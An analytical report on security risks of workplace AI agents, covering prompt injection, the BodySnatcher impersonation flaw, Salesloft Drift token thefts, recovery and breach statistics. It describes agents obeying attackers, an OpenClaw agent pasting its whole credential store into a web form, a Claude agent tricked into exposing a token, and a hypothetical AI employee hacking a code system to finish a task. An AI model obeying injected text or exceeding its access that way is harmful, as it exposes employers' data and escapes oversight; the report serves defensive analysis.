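The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate against Opus 4.6 would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt, not the 200th. The likely reason is that tests mix easy and hard targets. For example, if an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but an attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Retrying helps much less when the same model keeps rejecting the same trick for the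 same reason.

Other factors can raise the risk. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. An outsider who emails Dana's assistant usually can't see why an email failed, but can often get access to the same product and practise on it. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot before they had a working attack. With an attack that reliable, the first email to a real victim might well succeed, whatever the average success rate of ordinary attempts. The attacker can then send it to every other company that uses the product until the vendor notices. The 63% figure is therefore useful for showing why small percentages matter, but it doesn't reliably predict the risk to any particular company.

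### Impersonating an employee

An attacker who can pass for an administrator can give an agent instructions openly, because the agent is supposed to follow an administrator's orders. The BodySnatcher flaw (CVE-2025-12420) made such impersonation possible in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for help desks and other internal work. AppOmni, a security firm that sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, found the flaw and published the details.

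ServiceNow lets employees reach its chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then identifies the employee. For a new set of channels meant for AI agents, ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer and matched people to accounts by email address alone, without a second factor. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could impersonate that administrator to the chatbot.

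With this alone, Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, could send a message to the help desk in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address he didn't control. He calls the risk at this stage "relatively minimal".

A sample agent that ServiceNow had supplied to customers made this much worse, because it could create records in any table of the database and had the same identifier for every customer. Costello found that he could start the agent through the chatbot channel even if the company had never deployed it there, as long as it was active. He told it to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to require confirmation. Costello couldn't see the agent's request for confirmation, but he could guess that it was coming, so he waited eight to ten seconds and told the agent to proceed. He did the same for the second step,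 then used the normal "forgot password" page to log in with full control of the platform.

The confirmation step failed because the agent asked for confirmation from whoever had made the request, which was the attacker. A model immune to prompt injection would have had the same weakness, because the system had wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator and the model obeyed. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420*, lists the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that also applies to much software without a language model.

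BodySnatcher is therefore good evidence for the view that agents inherit old weaknesses, since a shared secret and a missing second factor are very old mistakes. It is also evidence that agents can make such mistakes far more damaging, because a one-way message that could only have annoyed the help desk became a way to take over the whole platform. AppOmni says that agents amplify the effect of traditional flaws, which is close to what both camps believe.

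ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the credentials and removing the sample agent. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. Changing a secret is easier than changing how a model reads email, which may partly explain why EchoLeak took months to fix. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of active exploitation, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), and GCVE's record also lists exploitation as "none". AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, referring to what an attacker could have done with it.

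### Stealing stored credentials

A thief who has an agent's access token can call the connected systems directly, without going through the model, as the thieves who stole tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat product did in 2025. This can give the thief more power than control of the agent would. For example, if an administrator has switched off deletion in the connector's menu, the assistant can't delete anything, but the thief still can if the token's own permissions allow it. The thief also avoids the refusals that a well-trained model sometimes gives.

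To steal an agent's credentials, an attacker needs access to wherever the agent keeps them. Kirk and Daly (2026) studied this for Okta in *Phishing the agent*, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often control through a messaging app. OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file, which it can also read. In one test, it asked a user to type a login into a Telegram chat, where anyone with access to the chat could later find the login.

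In one test that involved no attacker, researchers built a mock website for a pie business and told an OpenClaw agent to fill in its inquiry form, which asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent filled the email field with its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys (which let software log in to a service) and a token for the code-hosting site GitHub. Its standing instructions said it could use a tool for managing credentials, but nobody had asked it to reveal any.

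The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training that a company buying a hosted assistant from a large vendor is very unlikely to be running. The result shows what can happen when an agent can read its own secrets and the model is the only safeguard. Kirk and Daly report no failure rate, and their result does not establish how often mainstream agents fail in this way.

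Their tests with Anthropic's models are more relevant to ordinary companies, though they assume more. In one, OpenClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full access to the user's computer, and the attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account. The attacker asked the agent to display a login token in a window on the computer rather than in the chat, saying the chat was unsafe. The agent praised the attacker's caution and complied. The attacker then reset the agent, so it lost the earlier conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent the screenshot, which showed the token, to the chat.

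In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token and then immediately advised the user to revoke it. Claude-based agents refused many suspicious requests, particularly after repeated attempts. Okta concluded that companies should restrict what agents can access. This suits its business, since it sells identity controls for agents, but it also follows from the tests, because none of these tricks could have extracted a secret that the agent did not have.

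### Malicious connectors and packages

An attacker can also supply a connector that the agent uses. The connector's tool descriptions and results go into the model's context, so whoever controls the connector can put instructions there. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) treats connectors that use the Model Context Protocol as a route for prompt injection. A legitimate connector can also carry an attack if it fetches text that an attacker wrote.

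A malicious connector may not need to deceive the model, because it is software that runs with whatever access the company gives it. If the manufacturer installed a free connector for its customer database and entered the database login, the connector's author could copy the records directly, even if the assistant behaved correctly. Packages, the ready-made code that programmers install from public collections, raise the same problem, especially for agents that choose and install them. Gruss told Fortune that Aim had earlier run malicious code on developers' machines through their coding agents.

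The hard part for the attacker is getting the software installed. An administrator who reviews each connector is harder to fool than a model that reads every email, and most employees of a large company can't add a connector to a centrally managed assistant. But the administrator approves the connector as it is at the time of review, and its developer can change it later.

### Employees who misuse an agent

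An insider already has most of what other attackers are trying to get. *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, by DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, describes two simulated cases with Anthropic's Cowork. DTEX gave the instructions from a phone through Dispatch, a feature that passes them to the agent on the employee's computer.

In the first case, Cowork used a browser plug-in to open Salesforce, a customer database, where the employee was already logged in. It had Salesforce's own AI agent summarise the sales at risk, then pasted the summary into a draft email, all in 24 minutes. In the second case, Cowork packed selected files into an archive and transferred it through its own app in 10 minutes. DTEX did not attempt a complete theft, and the draft email was never sent.

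The agent did not disobey its user or break a technical rule in either case. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* notes that the researchers used simple prompts and no software bug. The plug-in used the employee's existing login, so it never had to enter a password.

DTEX's emphasis on speed is less convincing, because it did not time a person doing the same two jobs by hand. Its director of insider threat intelligence told CyberScoop that attacks that took a couple of hours six months earlier now take 10 to 30 minutes. But an employee who knows Salesforce could probably copy a summary into an email in well under 24 minutes. The agent is more useful to an insider who lacks the skill or is away from the desk, and to anyone else who gets the employee's phone.

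It also leaves the company with less evidence to investigate. Cowork runs under the employee's account, so its actions look much like the employee's own, although DTEX says the pattern of programs it starts can distinguish them. The instructions are harder to recover because they come from a phone that DTEX's software can't inspect. CyberScoop points out that a company that doesn't record prompts may be unable to tell whether an employee ordered a leak, an outsider's hidden text caused it, or the agent made a mistake.

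## How one compromise spreads through an identity

The manufacturer's systems decide what to allow by checking an identity, which is an account and the credentials that prove a request comes from it. They can't check who is controlling the software that sends the request. If hidden text in an email takes over Dana's sales assistant, the customer database still receives an ordinary request with a valid token and returns the records. The attack starts in the mailbox but can spread to any system that accepts the assistant's requests.

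How far a compromise spreads depends on what the attacker has obtained. An attacker who steers the assistant can use all five connectors, but only for the operations that the administrator left switched on. A thief with the assistant's Microsoft refresh token can read Dana's mail, calendar, files and chat at any hour, but not the customer database, because another vendor runs it and issues its own tokens. A thief who breaks into the assistant vendor's token store gets both sets of tokens, along with those of the vendor's other customers. The common warning that one incident exposes everything an agent can touch is therefore true only of some incidents.

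The company has some control over this, because it chooses which identity the agent uses.

### Three ways to give the assistant an identity

Dana's assistant uses delegated access for most of its work, so an intruder can read what Dana can read, within the limits of her consent. The intruder can also leave drafts in her mailbox and add notes to her customers' records, but can't reach her colleagues' mailboxes. The logs may show only Dana's name. If the administrator revokes the consent, the assistant stops and Dana can keep working. But if investigators can't tell whether the intruder used the assistant or Dana's password, they will probably suspend her account too, which stops her from working.

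The damage from delegated access can spread beyond one employee. Although the web hosting company Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, someone there signed up for Context.ai's AI office product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. An attacker later used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, according to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Trend Micro, which sells security software, reports as confirmed that the attacker then moved on to Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, settings that often contain secrets. It marks the alleged sale of Vercel's data as unverified because only the supposed thief has claimed it.

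The manufacturer could instead give the assistant its own account. An intruder could then read whatever that account can read. This might be less than Dana can read, if the administrator chose carefully, or much more, as with the service account behind the Monday report. The logs would show the assistant's name, so investigators could separate its reads from Dana's, but they would need the assistant's own records to find out who had asked for them. Disabling the account would stop the assistant and every scheduled job that depends on the account, but employees could keep working. Because it is hard to know which jobs those are, an administrator who finds a suspicious service account may hesitate to disable it for fear of stopping the next day's invoices.

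In the third design, one assistant serves the whole sales team. Suppose that 40 account managers have 25 customers each and that the assistant uses one broad account for everybody. An intruder can reach 1,000 customers, compared with 25 through Dana's delegated assistant. If the assistant reads all 40 mailboxes, the intruder could get in by sending an email to any of them. With shared memory, a false note saved while one manager is working may also turn up in another's briefing. The database's logs show the same account name for every request. Disabling the account takes the assistant away from all 40 people, which may delay the decision to do so.

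A vendor can avoid much of this by keeping a separate delegated token for each manager and using only that token for the manager's requests. One stolen token then exposes only that manager's 25 customers, although a thief who steals every token in the store can still reach all 1,000.

### The confused deputy problem

A shared account with broad access causes trouble even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a new account manager asks the shared assistant for the lowest price the company would accept from Dana's customer, the freight company. The manager's own account can't open the pricing file, but the assistant's account can, so the file service returns the file and the assistant answers. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a term decades older than language models. It occurs when a program with more authority than the person asking uses that authority to do what the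 person wants.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes one way a compromise can spread in a large company. An agent helps developers throughout the organisation and runs under enterprise credentials that give it access to proprietary source code and internal services. A developer who has no access to a code repository asks the agent to fetch something from it, and the agent does. An attacker who takes over that developer's account can do the same, and can have the agent send the material out. A stolen login with few permissions therefore lets the attacker use the agent's much broader access. The attack doesn't exploit a software flaw, because every component works as designed.

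Goel proposes an on-behalf-of token, which carries the requesting user's authority and no more. The file service would then refuse the new account manager whether the request came directly or through the assistant. But the company would have to manage many more tokens, and narrow permissions would interrupt some legitimate work. Goel, who works at Microsoft, offers the scenario as an illustration. The paper's small experiment, with an agent running on GPT-5.1 and ten runs per condition, tested four other risks, so it provides no figure for how often employees get forbidden files this way.

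On-behalf-of tokens also do nothing to prevent prompt injection, which can be seen as the same problem with a stranger in the employee's place. When the freight company's buyer, who has no authority at the manufacturer, hides an instruction in an email, Dana's assistant is the deputy. The assistant sends the file service a request for the pricing file, with a token that correctly identifies Dana. Dana is allowed to open the file, so the service returns it, even though the request originated with the buyer.

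### Three measures of an agent's reach

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agent deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take, and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible despite the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision.

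The manufacturer could apply them to its three designs like this:

| | Dana's delegated assistant | Service account for the Monday report | Shared assistant with one broad account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Dana's mail, calendar, files, chat and 25 customers; drafts and customer notes | Every customer account in the region; the team channel | All 1,000 customers, 40 mailboxes and the team's files; drafts and customer notes |
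| Effective blast radius | An intruder reads private material, adds false notes and writes misleading drafts | An intruder puts confidential or false customer data in the report | The same harm as for Dana, across the whole team, plus disclosure between colleagues |
| Maximum completed effect | A false note in a customer's record, or a leaked pricing file if any route out exists | Confidential data posted where a contractor can read it | False notes in 1,000 records, or a mass leak if any route out exists |

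The service account has a smaller reachable surface than the shared assistant, and it can't read anyone's mail. It still scores badly on the third measure because it posts its report without asking for approval. A company that counted only connected systems would probably have worried about it least.

The maximum completed effect for Dana's assistant depends on whether any route out exists. The assistant can't send mail, but if its chat window loads outside pictures, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, a malicious email could cause the loss of the pricing file. Otherwise, the email can apparently achieve no more than a false note. The measure is therefore only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its own systems. It also depends on the decision being independent, which it wasn't in BodySnatcher, where the sample agent asked the attacker for confirmation.

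OpenAI provides no scale for any of the three. They are most useful for comparing the same assistant before and after someone adds a connector, and less useful for ranking a sales assistant against a finance agent.

An approval step reduces the maximum completed effect much more than the blast radius. Suppose a hidden instruction makes Dana's assistant open the pricing file and write the company's lowest price into a draft to the buyer. Dana notices and deletes the draft, so the approval step has kept the price from the buyer. But by then the assistant has copied the price from the file service to its vendor's servers and on to the company that hosts the model. The price is also in the conversation history, and the assistant may have saved it to memory, where a later hidden instruction could make the assistant use it without opening the file again. The mail service stored the draft before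 Dana saw it, so a thief with a token for her mailbox could have copied it.

Dana's decision came after all of this and didn't reverse any of it. She can correct a false note in a customer's record, but she can't take back a price that a buyer has already seen. To limit this kind of harm, the company has to restrict what the assistant reads or block the other ways information can leave. If it has blocked all of them, reading the data does little damage by itself, and requiring approval before sending is good protection.

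### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to take customer data from many companies, in an attack that consisted almost entirely of reading data. The tokens came from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce. Drift stored tokens for its customers' systems to make those connections work.

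The intruder first got into the GitHub account where Salesloft's programmers kept their code. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. When CyberScoop reported on the breach in September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the account. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm investigating for Salesloft, found that the intruder had used GitHub access tokens to look for further secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had made it possible to reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

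From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used those tokens and an automated program to export data from one company's Salesforce account after another, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder queried records of customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then searched the exported text for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large amounts of data. Google's analysts concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials for further break-ins.

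Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, gives the most detailed account from a victim. Visitors to its website could contact it through Drift. On the evening of 12 August, the intruder used the Drift connection's credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next few days, they listed the types of record, counted them, studied how support staff handled cases and checked how many automated requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, the intruder returned from a different network address, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare worked out what had happened from the remaining logs. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers may have pasted into support requests. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them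 all.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google says the attacks then stopped. This was three days too late for Cloudflare, and nobody told the company about the theft until 23 August.

Salesloft's first account of the damage was also too narrow. It said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed. Google then told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

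The number of victims is uncertain. Google's analysts knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), and TechRadar's *Grubhub says hackers stole company data in recent breach* puts the figure at 31 or more by January 2026. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that the thieves compromised applications at more than 700 organisations, a stronger claim than Google's. A stolen token did not always lead to stolen data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the thieves tried one on Okta's own Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Still, 31 is surely too low, because many companies announce a breach only when the law requires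 it. Cloudflare estimates that there were "hundreds of organizations".

### What the AI product contributed

None of the accounts from Google, Salesloft or Cloudflare mentions the language model playing any part in the Drift thefts, though reports often make them sound like an attack on a model by describing Drift as an AI agent. The thieves didn't need to trick the chatbot or even talk to it. Any other product that held the same tokens in the same place would have exposed the same records.

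Two later thefts support this. In late October 2025, thieves broke into Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used its tokens to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta uses the phrase "target-rich environment" in both cases to mean a store of tokens belonging to hundreds of organisations, rather than an agent. In June 2026, an intruder added code to Klue, a market intelligence service, and the code collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the security firm Huntress lost business contacts and price quotes this way.

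Companies connect chatbots to their customer databases because a chatbot is more useful if it can recognise visitors and record sales enquiries, and it needs database access to do both. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift, the same chatbot as Cloudflare, but did not connect it directly to Salesforce. It says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

The permissions also seem too broad. A tool for website enquiries might reasonably have checked whether a visitor had a support case open, but it probably didn't need to export the text of every case. This is an ordinary failure of least privilege, and it supports the view that agents inherit old weaknesses. The thefts are strong evidence that attackers value places that store many tokens, but almost no evidence about how dangerous it is to let a language model choose its own steps. Agents are likely to make such places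 more common, because an assistant like Dana's needs five connections, while a website chatbot could work with one or two.

### Agents modelled on one employee

Some companies are starting to build agents that pretend to be a particular employee, whereas Dana's assistant only borrows her permissions. Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues, who work for Trend Micro's AI security business, call these agents employee digital twins and describe four layers: what the employee knows, how they write and speak, how they make decisions, and which colleagues defer to them. The first two layers are already in use, the third is emerging and the fourth is still theoretical. One vendor, Viven.ai, trains each twin on an employee's messages and work so that the twin can act when the employee is unavailable.

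A thief who got into Dana's twin could ask it which buyers she knows well, how she usually words a discount and what she does when a customer threatens to leave. The answers would expose her contacts as well as Dana, and would help the thief write a convincing message to any of them. Gelfand and colleagues give the example of a finance chief who has left the company. A forgotten bot with that person's authority might still approve invoices below $10,000, but a forgotten twin might persuade the controller to approve an "emergency" payment of $500,000, because it can word the request as the finance chief would have.

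They argue that the loss of a twin is permanent because a company can't reset a personality the way it resets a password. This is partly right, since Dana can't easily change how she writes, and a thief who copies a model trained on her data can keep using it. But by their own account, most twins in use today look things up in the employee's documents or call tools. For those, cutting off the thief's login stops him from questioning the twin, though he keeps any answers he has saved. A thief who had copied Dana's mailbox could also build a fair imitation of her with any good language model, so the twin mainly saves him work. In 2024, criminals without a twin took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup using faked video of its staff.

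Gelfand and colleagues predict that compromises of twins will overtake credential theft by the end of 2027, though they acknowledge that nobody has publicly documented one. They offer no measurements to support the prediction, and their employer sells products to protect twins.

In April 2025, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, predicted that AI employees with their own identities, rather than copies of a person's, would begin to appear on company networks within a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*. They would have their own memories, roles, corporate accounts and passwords. *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts them with the agents of the time, which mostly did single, well-defined jobs. Clinton said companies had yet to work out how to secure these accounts, how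 much network access to give them and who would answer for the AI employees' actions. He imagined an AI employee that hacks the system where its company merges and tests new code because that helps it finish a task, and asked who would be responsible if the agent had been running for a couple of weeks by then.

Giving an AI employee its own account answers only part of Clinton's question. The logs would show that the AI employee took an action, but the company can't discipline an account, so a person has to be responsible for it. A broad role also brings back the problem of accumulated permissions, because an AI employee that takes on new tasks every week could collect them much faster than a person. Clinton's list of unsolved problems is useful even if he got the date wrong. McKinsey's mid-2026 survey doesn't show whether he did. It found many large companies scaling agents, but the published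 percentages don't separate agents with their own accounts from those that use an employee's.

### Recovering from a compromise

OpenAI divides the response to an agent incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If the manufacturer shuts down Dana's assistant, a token the assistant has already passed to another service may still work. If the manufacturer revokes the token first, a job the assistant has already started may run to the end.

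The list of credentials is longer than the administrator's screen suggests. For Dana's assistant, it includes the Microsoft access and refresh tokens, the separate token for the customer database, the service account behind the Monday report and any login a connector uses for itself. The company also has to find the credentials that nobody remembers. Klue's intruder got in with one that someone had created for a prototype connection and never removed after the company abandoned the project.

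Any secrets in the data the intruder read must also be replaced, and in the Drift thefts this was the larger job. Revoking the Drift tokens closed the first route, but the thieves appear to have taken other keys and tokens that stay valid until each customer replaces them, as Cory Michal of AppOmni says in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026). Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to cancel the keys in each product themselves, because Salesloft could not do it for them. In January 2026, five months after the thefts, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a new data breach. TechRadar, citing BleepingComputer, traces it to credentials from the Drift thefts. The link rests on unnamed sources, but it fits what Google said the thieves were looking for.

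Cloudflare responded more thoroughly than most companies could. It disabled the Drift account, removed all of Salesloft's software, disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets.

The order of these steps matters. The intruder added code to Klue to harvest customers' tokens, so customers who reconnected before Klue removed the code might have handed over their new tokens as well. A compromise can also survive in an agent's memory. If a hidden instruction has led Dana's assistant to save a false rule, such as always copying a certain address on quotes, the assistant will still have that rule after the administrator gives it new tokens. Before reconnecting anything, the company should therefore review or delete everything the assistant has saved since the compromise began. It also has to remove the malicious email, or the assistant may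 find it in the next search and restart the attack.

Copies of company data are harder to withdraw than access, because an agent that has lost all access to a system can still answer questions using data it copied earlier. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's connections in August 2025, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the data they had last copied from Salesforce. There was no sign that those agents had been involved in the breach. To remove such data, a company has to ask the vendor to delete it, along with any backups from which someone could restore a twin or a memory.

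Finally, the intruder may have left tasks behind. The Monday report will run again next week unless someone pauses it. The assistant may have scheduled other jobs or passed work to another agent, which has its own tokens and may not stop when the first agent does. A draft the intruder wrote on Tuesday may still be in Dana's mailbox on Friday, and because it looks like her other drafts, she could send it herself. False notes in the customer database will stay there until someone corrects them, and if the database recorded the assistant's notes under Dana's name, she will have to go through them and try to remember which ones she wrote.

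## What incident reports and surveys show

Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks on workplace agents. One reason is that if an intruder's false notes carry Dana's name, investigators may record a compromise of Dana's account and never mention the sales assistant. People who claim to know how common the attacks are rely on four kinds of evidence, and often mix them. Investigated breaches show harm attackers have done. Records of attempts show what attackers try, including what fails. Researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, show what an attacker could do. Surveys show what security staff believe happened at their companies, or what worries them.

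The demonstrations are the most detailed of these, but they can't be used to estimate frequency, because researchers choose their targets and rarely publish their failures. Any such estimate has to come from the other three.

### Verizon's breach data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) combines anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers 31,861 security incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Of these, 22,625 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. EchoLeak would not count as a breach, because nobody has reported a victim.

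Leaving aside employees' errors and misuse, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials in 13%. But they abused credentials at some stage of the attack in 39% of breaches.

These categories don't separate AI agents from other software. Neither do Verizon's types of target, which are servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media. If a thief stole the tokens of Dana's assistant, an investigator would probably file the case under credentials. A prompt injection is harder to classify, and an investigator might record it as the hacking of a server. The data may therefore include attacks on agents, with no way to count them.

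Verizon treats the Drift thefts as a third-party breach. Such breaches rose from 30% to 48% of all breaches in a year, although the category is broad and includes flaws in a supplier's software. Verizon traces many of the prominent cloud cases to weak authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced and accounts with excessive permissions. These findings support the view that agents inherit old weaknesses, since a company that connects an assistant through a supplier adds to a problem that was already growing.

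After discussing those cloud accounts, Verizon advises companies to watch service and machine accounts, which "will likely be the ones leveraged in our potential agentic AI future". This is a cautious forecast, but Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, published *The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Confirms It* (2026) on the day Verizon released the report. The business site Rework went further, making two claims that Verizon's remark does not support. In *AI Agents Now Have More System Access Than Your Employees* (2026), Rework told executives that Verizon had "just named your AI agents as the next major attack target", and that the report described what attackers were already doing.

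Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), makes a similar mistake. It says that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but the report gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. The report also says that 67% of AI users log in through accounts that don't belong to the company, down from 72%. If these percentages describe the same people, unapproved use still nearly tripled, from about 11% of employees to about 30%, but most of that use is people typing into chatbots. Verizon's closest figure for shadow agents, which employees run without the security team's knowledge, is the share of users with unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, which is more than 15% at the average company.

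Verizon's data end in October 2025 and, as Verizon acknowledges in its release, predate the latest frontier models. According to McKinsey's survey, more large companies were scaling agents by mid-2026, so many of today's agents weren't running when these breaches happened.

### IBM's figures on attacks against AI

IBM's annual study with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, covers AI more directly. The 2026 study, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, reports on 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. Roughly one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications. This category is closer to attacks on agents than Verizon's categories are, but it also covers attacks on other systems, such as a public chatbot with no connectors or a bank's loan-scoring model.

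The breaches often had familiar causes, such as compromised APIs connected to the AI, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. IBM concludes that many came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems, not from flaws in a particular model. IBM sells products for securing both, so it had little commercial reason to prefer this conclusion.

Of the organisations that reported an attack on AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it. Across all organisations in the study, about 60% did not use access controls on AI models and data. The difference suggests that the controls help, though a company is also more likely to call its controls inadequate after someone has got past them.

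IBM's "one in five" is the share of breaches that involved an attack on an agent, not a company's chance of such an attack. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies use agents. In one year, 100 of the 1,000 have a breach, and 20 of those breaches involve an attack on an agent. The share of breaches is one in five, but only 2% of all companies, and 5% of those with agents, had such an attack. If better patching then prevents half of the other 80 breaches, the share rises to one in three (20 out of 60), although the agents are no less safe.

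Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk expert, makes the same point in an appendix to Verizon's report. Ransomware appeared in 48% of Verizon's breaches, but this does not mean that a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it and a contributor has enough detail to pass on. Prompt injection probably often goes unnoticed, since it can leave nothing more suspicious in the logs than an employee's assistant reading the employee's files.

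### Attempts and attackers' interest

Counts of attempted attacks would show whether attackers prefer agents to other targets, but few exist. Microsoft has counted hidden marketing prompts, but these were meant for publicity rather than theft.

Articles that give figures on attacks against AI often also give figures on attackers who use AI, and readers can easily mistake the second kind for the first. Verizon's report analyses 793 attackers whom Anthropic caught misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* reports a 56% increase in "AI-driven attacks", led by deepfake impersonations and malware made with AI. Criminals can use both against companies that have never installed an agent.

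Sophos addresses attacks on agents more directly in its AI Security 2026 report, published on 22 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Sophos says that attackers are targeting the credentials and permissions around workplace AI, and that agents' identities have become a valuable target. It lists OAuth tokens, AI service credentials, developer tools and exposed AI infrastructure among the targets. The Drift thefts make this plausible, at least for tokens, but the article doesn't include a count of attempted or successful attacks.

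The most striking figure in that article is a 466.7% increase in active AI agents over a year, which Sophos takes from BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. The figure measures growth in the number of agents, not in attacks on them. It also means little without a starting number, since a company that went from 3 agents to 17 would show the same increase.

### What security leaders report

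In August 2025, the research firm OpinionRoute surveyed 200 North American security leaders for 1Password, which sells password and access management software. Half said their organisation had experienced a "confirmed or suspected" cyber incident caused by AI or AI agents in the previous six months, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey*. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, even if the respondents were typical of security leaders.

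The wording is a bigger problem, because a respondent could answer yes if a thief had taken an agent's tokens, an agent had deleted a folder by mistake, or someone suspected that a colleague had pasted a contract into a chatbot. The first is an attack on an agent. A company would deal with the second by giving the agent fewer permissions or testing it better, and the third might never have happened. The 50% figure doesn't show how many respondents were reporting each kind of incident.

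In a survey covered by Security Boulevard, 63% of respondents named employees who unknowingly give AI agents access to sensitive data as the biggest internal threat. The article's headline calls the agents themselves the "biggest threat to cybersecurity", but the finding is about employees and excludes threats from outside the company, such as criminals and foreign governments.

A 2026 survey by SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity threats, covered 750 security leaders and practitioners at organisations with at least 500 employees in North America and several European countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* reports that non-human identities (NHIs) accounted for 31% of intrusions, compared with 17% for social engineering (tricking people). It adds that 68% of respondents had suffered an identity-related event, "with NHI-related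 misuse at 42%". The 42% could be a share of all respondents, or about 315 people, or a share of only those who had suffered an event, or about 214.

SpyCloud's 31% is also hard to reconcile with Verizon's data, in which abuse of credentials, whether people's or software's, began only 13% of breaches. The figures could both be right if many intruders reached a service account through a software flaw, or if the two samples covered very different companies. Still, Verizon's figure comes from case records and SpyCloud's from survey answers, so Verizon's deserves more weight on how breaches begin.

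| Study | Respondents | What they reported | Share | What else the figure may include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 200 security leaders | Confirmed or suspected incident caused by AI or agents in six months | 50% | Suspicions, agents' own mistakes, chatbots |
| SpyCloud, 2026 | 750 security leaders and practitioners | Misuse of a non-human identity | 42% | Service accounts, keys and tokens unrelated to agents |
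| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had a breach | Attack on AI models or applications | About 20% | AI without tools or connectors |

No two rows measure the same thing, so the figures don't show that the problem shrank from 50% to 42% in a year, or to 20%. IBM's figure still helps to interpret 1Password's. Organisations that have had a breach, like those IBM studied, should report more attacks on AI than organisations in general, yet IBM found far fewer than 1Password's half. The most likely explanation is that most of 1Password's incidents were suspicions, mistakes or leaks by employees, which IBM would not have counted.

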